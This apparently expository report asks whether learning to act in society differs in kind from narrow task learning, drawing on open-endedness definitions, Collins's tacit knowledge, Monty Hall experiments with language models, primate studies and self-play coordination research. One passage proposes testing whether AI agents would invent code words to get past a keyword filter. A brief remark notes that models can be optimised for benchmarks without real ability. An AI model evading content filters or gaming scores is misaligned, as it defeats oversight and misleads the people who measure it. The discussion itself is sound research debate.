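# Does learning to act in society differ in kind from learning a narrow task? The question for machine learning

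## What the question asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn a skill from data or trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers train and score most of these programs on tasks with a clear goal and a clear measure of success, such as winning a game, labeling a picture or finding an answer. Much of what people learn is less clearly defined. Someone who moves to a new country, starts trading in a market or tries to build a good reputation is also learning, but their success depends on other people, who are learning too.

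The question is whether learning to act in society differs in kind from learning a narrow task, or is the same ability applied to a harder problem. A difference in kind is one that more of the same training, on larger models, would not close. If the difference is only one of degree, rising scores in mathematics and programming are also progress, perhaps slow, towards competence among people. Otherwise, we can infer little from those scores about how a system will do in a town, a market or an office.

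### Narrow tasks

In narrow task learning, somebody fixes the goal, the scorer and the range of situations before training, and none of them reacts to the learner. For a program that learns to pass coding tests, the goal is working code, the scorer runs the tests and counts the passes, and the range of situations is the set of problems the tests come from. The tests do not change as the program improves.

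Four terms from current practice will come up often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as a process in which a model takes in billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio and gradually picks up the patterns in them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by checking the output. In the simplest case, described in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in-context learning happens during use, when the model adapts to the material it is given without changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

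*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with verifiable rewards, lists their advantages: the check takes almost no resources to run, it returns the same score every time, and it is hard for a model to game as long as it matches the real goal. But someone must first find a task that a program can check. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that if evaluators can specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark (a standard test on a fixed set of tasks), developers can also optimise for it, so a high score need not mean that the model has the underlying ability.

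That is a reason to distrust benchmark scores, but it doesn't yet show anything special about society. Housework is also messy and hard to score, even though a sink works the same way whoever is washing up.

### A shop in an unfamiliar town

Suppose a company puts an AI agent, meaning a model that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, in charge of a small shop in a town it knows nothing about. The agent has to learn local customs, such as whether haggling is friendly or rude, who gets served first, and what not to sell during a festival. It has to set prices, and the baker across the road will change hers in response. It also needs suppliers to trust it enough to deliver before it pays. This report returns to the example because it involves culture, finance and reputation together. The experiments that Kapoor and colleagues survey include a similar one, in which the AI company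 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude manage a small office shop with real customers and real money.

A program can score the shop by reading its bank balance every night, which is as verifiable as a unit test. Unlike a unit test's result, though, the balance depends on what people think of the agent, because customers, rivals and suppliers watch it, form opinions and change what they do. A forecast of tomorrow's bread price may stop being true once the agent acts on it, a problem that researchers study as performative prediction. The owner can also only partly set the goal, because the townspeople have their own views of fair dealing.

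Socially embedded learning is learning where success depends on other agents who observe, judge and adapt to the learner. The word "embedded" has a history in AI. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre distinguished an agent's embodiment from its embedding, which is its structural relationship to the world around it, and wanted the study of agents to include the conventions they maintain. Agre's main interest was how agents maintain relationships to useful objects, while the definition here emphasizes people, or other agents, who respond.

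All three verbs in the definition matter, because much research with a social subject falls outside it. Google DeepMind (2022) trained agents to visit coloured spheres in an order they could not guess, by following a bot that always took the correct route. The agents learned from the bot, but nothing in the set-up requires the bot to form a view of its follower or to change its route because of the follower. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), a language model compares the agent's behaviour in each finished conversation with the cultural norms for the scenario and gives it a "social reputation score" of −1, 0 or 1, from which the agent learns. This training signal closely resembles a test suite, with a judge model in place of the unit tests, whereas reputation in the shop is what suppliers believe and act on.

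Social embedding doesn't require a whole society, however. One baker who responds to a price cut is enough to make the learning socially embedded in the sense used here, though a single baker can't produce every effect that a town can. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) requires much more of a society. Its members must have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. By that definition, two or three agents haggling over a price are too few to be a society. A commercial chatbot with an enormous public doesn't qualify either, because its conversations leave no lasting relationships.

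### Open-endedness, and who is watching

People often conflate social learning with open-ended learning. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022 and found very few that tried to define it. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something new to that observer.

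Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, ask for more. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be game strategies, aircraft designs or scientific papers. An observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t artefacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if

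$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artefact, and a still less predictable one comes later. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that a longer history always makes a given artefact easier to predict. An open-ended system is both. Their test case is a television that shows random noise. A viewer can learn the statistics of the noise, and after that nothing new ever comes, so the television is learnable but not novel. If somebody keeps switching it to an arbitrary new kind of noise, novelty returns, but the old channels give no help with the next one and learnability goes. This is also their complaint about the simpler definition, which does not clearly exclude such noise.

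Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. The observer's loss function determines which features of an artefact are worth predicting, and Hughes and colleagues require only that the observer choose it without knowledge of the system. Memory matters, because a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can't use it to learn the chain rule. The length of time the observer watches matters too. AdA, an agent that learns more and more tasks in a simulated 3D world, keeps producing novelty for about a month of training and then levels off. Prior knowledge can rule out open-endedness entirely. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself the game to a superhuman level.

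Whether running a shop is open-ended therefore depends on the observer, and a property that varies with the observer is a poor basis for a deep distinction between two kinds of learning. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree.

There is a more direct reason to keep the two notions apart. The observer in this definition watches and learns but cannot intervene in the system. The townspeople do little else. Either property can occur without the other:

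| | Not socially embedded | Socially embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Not open-ended** | Passing a fixed set of coding tests | A new worker learning the settled rules of a care home |
| **Open-ended** | POET, a program that breeds ever harder obstacle courses together with agents that can cross them | A research laboratory whose papers rivals review, use and answer |

The care home example comes from *NormGym* (2026), a test in which a newcomer must work out a community's hidden rule from how its members behave and whom they publicly sanction. In a real care home, colleagues watch the new worker, correct her mistakes and adjust how far they trust her, but after some months the rules no longer surprise her. POET, by contrast, generates unpredictable terrain for a long time, though Hughes and colleagues expect the novelty to run out eventually, and its agents form no opinions of one another. The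 laboratory example is Hughes and colleagues' own informal illustration, with a research student elsewhere as the observer. Its social part comes from the referees and rivals.

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, fits the grid badly. Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended though narrow. It improved by self-play, training against copies of itself, so its opponent adapted too. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so its success didn't depend on anyone's judgement of how it played.

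The shop is always in the right-hand column, and its row depends on the town. In a town where customs are settled and the baker keeps to her habits, an observer will eventually have seen everything that happens in the shop, but perhaps never in a town where rivals keep inventing new things to sell. Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, think that human life is normally like the second town. Oudeyer remarks there that ants also have a rich social environment, but that it does not constantly change, whereas cultural evolution keeps giving people new rules for new social games. He calls the result a special family of problems. This is a claim about a difference in kind, which could mean several things.

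### Three senses of "different in kind"

On the **formal** reading, mathematical guarantees that hold for narrow tasks fail for socially embedded ones. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making this case. The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent works in the same world it trained in, and that this world will not change. But billions of inventive agents largely determine what happens next in the real world, and nobody could have listed some of the outcomes beforehand, let alone given them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The argument also applies to events outside society, such as natural disasters, so it supports a distinction between closed and open worlds, with other people as one large source of openness.

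Two results would refute the formal claim. One is a similarly strong guarantee for a learner whose neighbours react to it, without an assumption that fixes their reactions in advance. The other is a proof that the social case is itself a narrow task. Such a proof would treat the baker's state of mind as one more hidden part of a larger, fixed environment, making the shop an ordinary task with an enormous number of states. Lehman and colleagues accept that some extensions of reinforcement learning meet their criticism in theory, but deny that they do so in practice.

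Even if the formal difference stands, it may not matter much. A model could run the shop well without a theorem guaranteeing that it would. The opposing bet is roughly that scale and the ability of large networks to generalise will solve the problem. Lehman and colleagues say only that this bet may be optimistic.

The **representational** claim is that training on narrow tasks does not supply the concepts that social life requires. An agent trained only to fix code may understand bugs well but have no concept of an insult. Pretraining complicates this claim, because text from much of the internet includes many examples of insults, debts and favours. If training on more text were enough to supply the concepts, the difference would be one of training data, and more of the same training would remove it.

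So the claim has to be about what an agent can't learn by reading. One candidate is norms, the rules of behaviour that a community enforces with sanctions. *Reading the Room* (2026) argues that norms vary too much between communities and change too fast for pretrained knowledge to keep up, so an agent must infer them on the spot from what people punish. Often the punishment doesn't show which rule the offender broke. If a customer stops coming, for example, the agent has to work out that this was a sanction and what it was for. That sounds distinctively social, although a programmer tracing a fault from an uninformative error message is doing something rather similar.

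Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model further on code and mathematics and another on social tasks, then putting both into a community whose rules neither has seen. If the extra training helped the first copy as much as the second, that would count strongly against the representational claim. It would also count against the claim if a single general factor, one statistical dimension of ability, accounted for scores on both kinds of task.

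The boldest claim is the **constitutive** one, that social competence partly consists in being a recognised member of a group. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) defines a "socialized agent" as one that belongs to a society with authority over it, is aware of that society's culture and acts appropriately within it. The sociologist Harry Collins takes the related view that knowledge is a property of societies.

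Suppose the company copies the shop's agent, with its records, after ten good years and uses the copy to run a shop across town under a new name. The copy knows everything the original knows, but the suppliers still want cash. No amount of training would change that, because the copy lacks the suppliers' trust, which depends on what they believe about it.

The obvious reply is that credit is a status, like the right to vote, and not a skill. If the constitutive claim means only that members have membership, it is true but irrelevant to machine learning. It becomes relevant if it also means that recognition changes what one can learn, for example because suppliers warn their regulars about a bad harvest and neighbours correct someone they regard as one of their own. An experiment could refute this version of the claim. It would give an unrecognised agent the same warnings and corrections by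 another route, then test whether the agent learns to judge situations in the town as well as the members do. If it does, recognition mattered only as a way to get information, and a machine could do without it.

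## Knowledge as a property of societies

Harry Collins places knowledge in societies because no individual decides what counts as knowing something. He writes in *The New Orthodoxy* (2008) that "individuals propose but only the collectivity disposes." For example, anyone can coin a word or try a new greeting, but the community settles which ones survive.

The strongest form of the constitutive view holds that being competent among a group of people means meeting their current standards. Those standards keep shifting and consist largely of tacit knowledge, which people use and pass on but have not written down. A learner who takes no part in the group's conversation can copy only what has already been written down, so it is always behind. If that is right, the shop's agent will keep misjudging the town as long as it takes no part in the town's conversations.

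### Salutes and greetings

Collins and Kusch (1998), in *The shape of actions*, divide human actions into two types. People perform mimeomorphic actions, such as a salute or a golf swing, with the same movements every time. Polimorphic actions, such as a greeting or a love letter, have to vary with the social situation. Someone who greeted his colleagues every morning in the same words and tone would soon seem to be joking or unwell. The same movement can also serve for different actions. Collins points out that the same signature may pay a bill, finish a declaration of love or surrender a country.

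An observer who knows nothing about armies can record a salute and build a machine that reproduces it. Recordings of greetings are much less useful, because the right greeting next time depends on who is being greeted and what has happened since yesterday. Only someone who understands the society can judge that, and people gain this understanding through socialisation, by growing up or working in the group. Collins and Kusch conclude that automation succeeds only where a job can be done with mimeomorphic actions, which, like the salute, can be reproduced by copying the behaviour.

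Some mimeomorphic actions are also too complicated to mechanise, an obstacle that *Ways of Going On: An Analysis of Skill Applied to Medical Practice* distinguishes from the need for socialisation. The distinction helps with messy tasks such as housework, where a robot may fail at washing up because wet plates are awkward to hold. An agent that offers the baker a discount can easily perform the movements, but whether the offer is a favour or an insult depends on the town's customs.

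Cycling involves both types of action. Engineers have built machines that balance on a bicycle using gyroscopes and feedback. Riding in traffic also requires understanding local conventions, which differ between Chinese and American streets, and in 2008 Collins thought that no foreseeable machine could grasp them. Driverless taxis have since made his view harder to defend.

The argument behind the distinction goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a programmer gives a machine one rule for dinner parties (bring a bottle of wine) and another for restaurants (buy one there). The machine then needs a rule for telling a dinner party from a restaurant, a rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought that people escape this regress because they deal with the world directly, through skilled bodies, without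 consulting an internal description of it. Collins takes the problem from Dreyfus but objects that this solution would suit a rabbit just as well. Groups of animals hardly differ from one another in how they live (there are no vegetarian cats or dogs, he notes), but human groups do.

So for Collins the body matters little and immersion in a group's language matters a great deal. He cites tests in which judges talked with colour-blind people and people who see colour but could not tell them apart, because colour-blind people spend their lives surrounded by talk about colour. Collins, a sociologist, also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when real ones questioned him. These results make it harder to use Collins against language models, since language is the one thing such models get in quantity, and his case has to rest on which language they get.

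### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, make that case from Collins's fieldwork. He had sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum. The author was a physics professor, and one respondent praised the text, the equations and the figures. They all chose to ignore it anyway. Collins put together eight reasons, the first his own and the other seven from the physicists:

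- Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something about the style was wrong, in a way that is hard to spell out.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
- He had little record of scientific achievement.
- The journal and the paper kept publishing and citing the same few people.
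- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of this as tacit knowledge that physicists acquire by talking in small, closed groups. Language models have no access to those conversations.

Several of the reasons look easier to compute than that suggests. A program can count an author's publications and map who cites whom, and "never heard of him" is roughly a count of how often a name has come up. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might happen to arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They answer that a filter based on frequency would also reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists know they might be missing an unknown Einstein (one respondent said so) and will briefly consider a wild claim if its author has earned respect. This is a good argument against a crude frequency count,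 but it is hard to say whether it also works against a language model, because Collins and Thorne don't report giving the paper to one.

Collins and Thorne have a better example of knowledge that text leaves out. In the early days of the TEA laser, scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential, but people could copy the habit without knowing why it worked. The explanation was written down later. Collins and Thorne think that knowledge generally moves from talk to text in this way, while new tacit knowledge keeps forming. A model that learns from text can therefore appear to improve every year without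 ever having access to new tacit knowledge before it is written down.

### Goats after the apocalypse

The experiment uses the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game-show host. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because A had a 1/3 chance of holding the car and the host's move does not change that, so B now has the remaining 2/3.

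In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It recommended switching, even though anyone could see where the car was. About a year later, models got it right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's version on the internet, or that developers had inserted the answer by hand. To test this, they needed a variant nobody had written about, so in the last week of April 2025 they asked 20 models what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse played the same game.

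All 20 advised switching to B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it made no difference. Collins and Thorne then explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They discarded four of the 14 replies, two for giving no reasons and two because the respondents got stuck disputing the original solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. In that case the contestant should stay with A, which holds a goat with probability 2/3.

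Even if the four discarded replies count as failures, 10 of 14 people against none of 20 models is a large gap. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the people had just heard the standard answer. Asking them again about the same game, now with an apocalypse in it, strongly hinted that the apocalypse mattered. The models got no such hint. Half of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so they were hardly independent respondents, and all 20 are now old.

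Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which a settled body of writing is so dominant that models overlook a small change, even one that makes the usual answer absurd. Nikhil Anand, a blogger, told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's cat, which starts the experiment alive. When he asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat with room for both, it gave a complicated series of trips, borrowed from the puzzle that also has a wolf and a cabbage.

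They admit that one could describe the apocalypse result in the same way, which weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. The models' training data presumably included the facts that goats give milk and that cars need petrol. If the models overlooked one word in the prompt because the rest resembled a famous puzzle, they failed through careless reading, which more training might well correct, and not through a lack of knowledge that only members of a society can have.

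Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the new prompt within a year or two because their paper will spread the answer, or sooner if developers add it by hand. They think this would change nothing, because the models would have absorbed the updated human discussion and would fail again on the next problem people hadn't discussed.

One of their own trials does not fit this well. Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably nobody had written about that version. Collins and Thorne say that how the model did it "remains a puzzle". The obvious explanation is that the model had learned something general, from the glass doors or from elsewhere, about clues that reveal where the car is.

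### Words that get past a filter

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) defend a version of the view closer to Dreyfus's. They work in enactive cognitive science, whose followers think of language as something people do together, so that no dataset could contain it. In their account, language requires a body, participation with others who complete and correct what one says, and precarity, or having something to lose. They find none of these in language models.

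Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak. Social media platforms automatically filter posts that contain certain words, so users who need to talk about death, sex or mental health invent substitutes. "Dead" becomes "unalive", and "sex workers" becomes "accountants". Birhane and McGann argue that these users care enough about the conversation to find a way round the filter, and share enough experience to guess what a new word means when they first meet it, while a model lacks both the care and the experience. They say a model could swap words if prompted, but would be unlikely to do so unprompted to keep a conversation going. If models could feel pressure to keep a conversation going, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to discuss.

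Birhane and McGann did not run an experiment, and their argument joins two claims: that nothing is ever at stake for a model, and that a model therefore won't invent a code word when a filter blocks a task it is pursuing. The first claim could be true and the second false, because pursuing a goal may be enough. A fair test would put several agents with a shared job behind a keyword filter, give them no hint about substitutes, and observe whether they coin any and whether the others pick them up. A harder test, closer to Collins, is whether a human community would adopt a word that an agent had proposed.

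Collins would disagree with Birhane and McGann about the role of the body, given his example of colour-blind people who can talk competently about colour. People who hold the constitutive view disagree about what membership requires, so it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to satisfy them all.

### Models as markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They compare models to markets, bureaucracies and print. A market price compresses scattered information about production and demand into one number, which buyers and sellers can use without understanding what lies behind it. This compression is lossy, so nobody can recover the details from the price. A large model similarly compresses text and pictures, and also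 lets people rework the material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, a model is not the kind of thing that can learn to live in society, any more than the price of bread is. Collins does ask whether a model has learned to do so. He treats it as something like an apprentice who has not been allowed into the workshop, and he can describe what would have to change.

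They also disagree with him about where intelligence comes from. Collins and Thorne treat knowledge as the achievement of groups, whereas Farrell and colleagues start with individuals, who perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. Markets and libraries pass on and organise what these individuals produce, and would be useless without them. They add that no principle prevents an artificial system from having these abilities one day, but that making large models bigger will not produce them.

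That is a difference in kind, but it separates agents from large models and has little bearing on how social tasks differ from narrow ones. Being a social technology also doesn't prevent something from acting in society and adapting to it. Companies are social technologies too, and they set prices, win or lose their suppliers' trust, and change their habits when customers leave. Whatever we call the model in charge of the shop, it places orders and the baker responds, so we can still ask whether it gets better at this.

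### Children, apes and kayaks

Research on the origins of human abilities bears on the disagreement about individuals and groups. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two explanations. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, they should outperform them by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, young children who have not yet been to school should outperform other apes on social tasks but do about as well as them on physical ones.

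The team gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, covered space, quantities and causes. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what somebody was looking at or trying to do.

| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
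|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The range in the last column covers both ape species. Chimpanzees beat the children at using a tool and adding up quantities. Taken at face value, the results are evidence against a single general ability and for a separate social one.

The comparison between children and apes calls for caution, partly because a human experimenter ran every test, so the children were interpreting the behavior of their own species and the apes were not. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and, to their surprise, found largely comparable results. Monkeys may be cleverer than people thought, or the tasks may be too coarse to detect real differences in ability. Findings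 about primate evolution also need not apply to machines, because developers can train them on anything in any order.

Herrmann and colleagues think children use their early social skills to acquire language, then to learn practical skills from experts, and eventually to learn mathematics. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich similarly argue that human populations live almost everywhere on Earth because they accumulate, over generations, knowledge that no individual could work out in a lifetime.

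One of their examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in Arctic ice at King William Island in 1846. It was the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration and carried an extensive library. Everyone died, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived. A population can also lose what it knows. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in Greenland, and for about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks or bows. They remembered them but could not make them until migrants from Baffin Island showed them how.

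Often nobody understands why a practice works. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that can poison them, but women who follow the same taboos give quite different reasons for them. Children seem predisposed to adopt practices without understanding them. When an adult demonstrates how to open a puzzle box, children copy even the visibly unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them.

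All this supports Collins in locating much of human competence in groups. Boyd and colleagues also explain, however, why copying alone achieves nothing, and here they side with Farrell and colleagues. Suppose that the right behaviour is worth *b*. Individual learners always find it, at a cost *c*. Imitators pay nothing, but they get it right only with probability *p*(*q*), which falls as the share of imitators *q* rises, because more of them copy other imitators and the world changes in the meantime. Imitation spreads as long as it pays better than learning, until

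$$b\,p(q^*) = b - c$$

At that point everybody gets *b* − *c*, which is what they would get if nobody imitated. Culture helps a population only if it also improves the supply of good ideas. People can improve it, for instance, by experimenting when the evidence is clear and copying when it isn't, by building on small improvements, or by copying the most successful person.

A model that had only learned to predict human text would be a pure imitator in this sense. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets it discover some things for itself, but in the shop it would also have to discover what the customers object to.

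The human evidence also blurs the line between social and narrow learning, because much of what people learn from each other is technical. Building a good kayak depends on the properties of wood and water, not on the paddler's social identity. Amundsen, a foreigner, needed the Netsilik to teach him but did not have to become one of them. Culture is a distinct route to competence, but it leads to narrow skills as well as social ones.

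### Can anything refute the view?

The best reply to Collins is that language models are already partly embedded in society. They learn from text that people wrote for one another, and tens of thousands of workers rate their answers. When developers also train a model on conversations with users, or adjust it after complaints, the public corrects it much as colleagues correct a newcomer. Collins and Thorne accept much of this. They think neural networks have succeeded because they come closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies, and they object only that the embedding is incomplete.

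But if embedding comes in degrees, social competence may too. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model that acquires physicists' understanding from their conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. It would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as he does, because learning from talk takes structured exposure. They also worry that unrestricted speech would overwhelm a model with material from outside any circle of experts. These are serious practical problems, but an engineer might solve them by choosing what to train a model on and in what order.

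Collins has changed his account of where machines fail. In 2008 he wrote that a machine would have to be embedded in society to pass a well-designed Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, and he proposed a simple version based on editing short passages. By 2026 he and Thorne were calling language models "astonishingly convincing zombies" that appear to have even human socialisation, and saying that they fail where nobody has written anything yet. Their theory risks ruling nothing out, because they can reclassify every counterexample. When a model succeeds, they say that the answer was in the text or that somebody put it in by hand. Even original research by machines would not count against them. If computers contribute new knowledge in some field, they write, the field must be close to "hypernormal", their term for a science so settled that progress consists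 of solving set puzzles.

Under the theory, the problems that models fail on should change as new tacit knowledge arises. Collins and Thorne predict that models will fail on problems nobody has discussed. Researchers could test this by keeping such problems secret and trying them on successive generations of models. The apocalypse prompt is no longer much use for this test, since any later success could come from having the paper in the training data.

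Collins and Thorne have begun another test that may be more informative. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all said no. They plan to keep asking while politically sponsored research on the question adds to the literature. If the models' answers shift as the volume of that research grows and medical experts' answers don't, that would be good evidence that experts have a way of judging sources that the models lack.

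The evidence so far supports the claim that anyone outside a conversation hears things late. People can catch up, as Amundsen did in two winters. Whether a model can depends on whether it can infer a group's customs from what it sees there and retain them afterwards. NormGym tests the first ability, and the second is the problem of continual learning.

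## Conventions and the limits of self-play

Collins's examples involve knowledge that is hard to put into words. A convention can be easy to state ("drive on the left") and still be impossible to work out alone, since it is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate and works only because others follow it.

Self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, has trouble with conventions. An agent training with copies of itself will agree with them on which side of the road to drive on, but the drivers it meets later may have picked the other side.

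### Why self-play is safe in chess

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, whatever one player wins the other loses. The goal of self-play in these games is to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

Suppose the first player wins *v* on average at the equilibrium. Her opponent can't do better by switching to another strategy. Since his gains are exactly her losses, no switch of his can push her below *v* either. Write *u* for her average winnings and (*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) for the equilibrium:

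$$u(s_1^*, s_2) \ge u(s_1^*, s_2^*) = v \quad \text{for every } s_2$$

So she gets at least *v* whether she faces a copy of herself, a grandmaster or somebody moving at random. In a balanced game, this means she doesn't lose on average to anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with equal probability. Nobody can beat it in the long run, but it doesn't take advantage of someone who always plays rock.

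The proof depends on his gains being her losses. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, show what happens without that. Two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One agent learns *a* in self-play and another learns *b*. Each is perfect with its own copy, and together they get nothing. MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss the strategy's vulnerability:

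$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s) = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i})$$

This is player *i*'s payoff with its training partners minus its payoff with the worst possible new ones. It is zero at an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. In the matching game it is 1, the highest possible payoff.

A third player can break the guarantee even when the players' winnings add up to a constant. In another of their examples, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. Suppose 1 and 2 attack each other while 0 relaxes. This is an equilibrium because player 0 gains nothing by defending, and if only one of the other two switched to attacking player 0, he would lose to his rival whatever he gained from 0. But if 1 and 2 both switch at once, player 0 loses to both of them. An equilibrium protects against one player changing strategy at a time, which is enough only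 when there is one opponent.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. The reward for choosing the same lever is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If the players choose different levers, they get nothing.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1.0 and gets that score with its own copy. A separately trained agent also settles on one of the nine, but nothing in the game determines which, so the two match one time in nine and their expected score is about 0.11. Self-play that maximises the team's score would never choose the 0.9 lever. That lever is the only one that differs from all the others, and therefore the only choice a stranger can predict. Two players who both see this get 0.9.

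More training doesn't help here, because the agent already has the highest possible training score. The developer can't tell from that score that the agent will fail with a stranger.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agent optimises. It starts with the game's symmetries Φ, the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers. During training the agent plays with a copy of itself to which the algorithm has applied a random relabelling φ:

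$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies and *J* is their expected joint score. An agent that favours the third lever now meets partners who favour any of the nine, so its expected score is 1/9. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so the agent learns to pull it. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, agents trained with other-play scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary results, with people.

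So agents can learn to coordinate with some strangers without any data about them. But other-play assumes that the stranger's designer was also preparing for strangers. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on, so the designers still need a convention, but about learning rules rather than levers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explicitly treats the problem as recommending an algorithm to all players, and describes the original proof that other-play is optimal as informal.

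People might not solve the lever game this way. Real levers have positions and colours, and two people might both go for the one on the far left. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem, in which two friends who have lost each other in New York must guess where to meet. They have a chance because they share ideas about which places stand out. Other-play is designed to ignore such clues.

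### Diplomacy with and without strangers

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all give orders at the same time, and in the "no-press" variant they cannot talk. Only one player can win outright, but players have to cooperate to make progress. For example, one player's unit can support another's attack, and the support works only if it matches the attacker's order exactly.

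Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, so one neural network generates a shortlist and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium over the shortlisted actions, plays it, and trains both networks on the outcome. It also searches for actions missing from the shortlist by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in a good action and keeping the new version if it does better.

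In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It averaged 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of luck. But an agent the team trained to exploit DORA beat it in 90.5% of games. DORA only approximates an equilibrium, and the guarantee requires an exact one. Superhuman play is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an agent is safe against every opponent.

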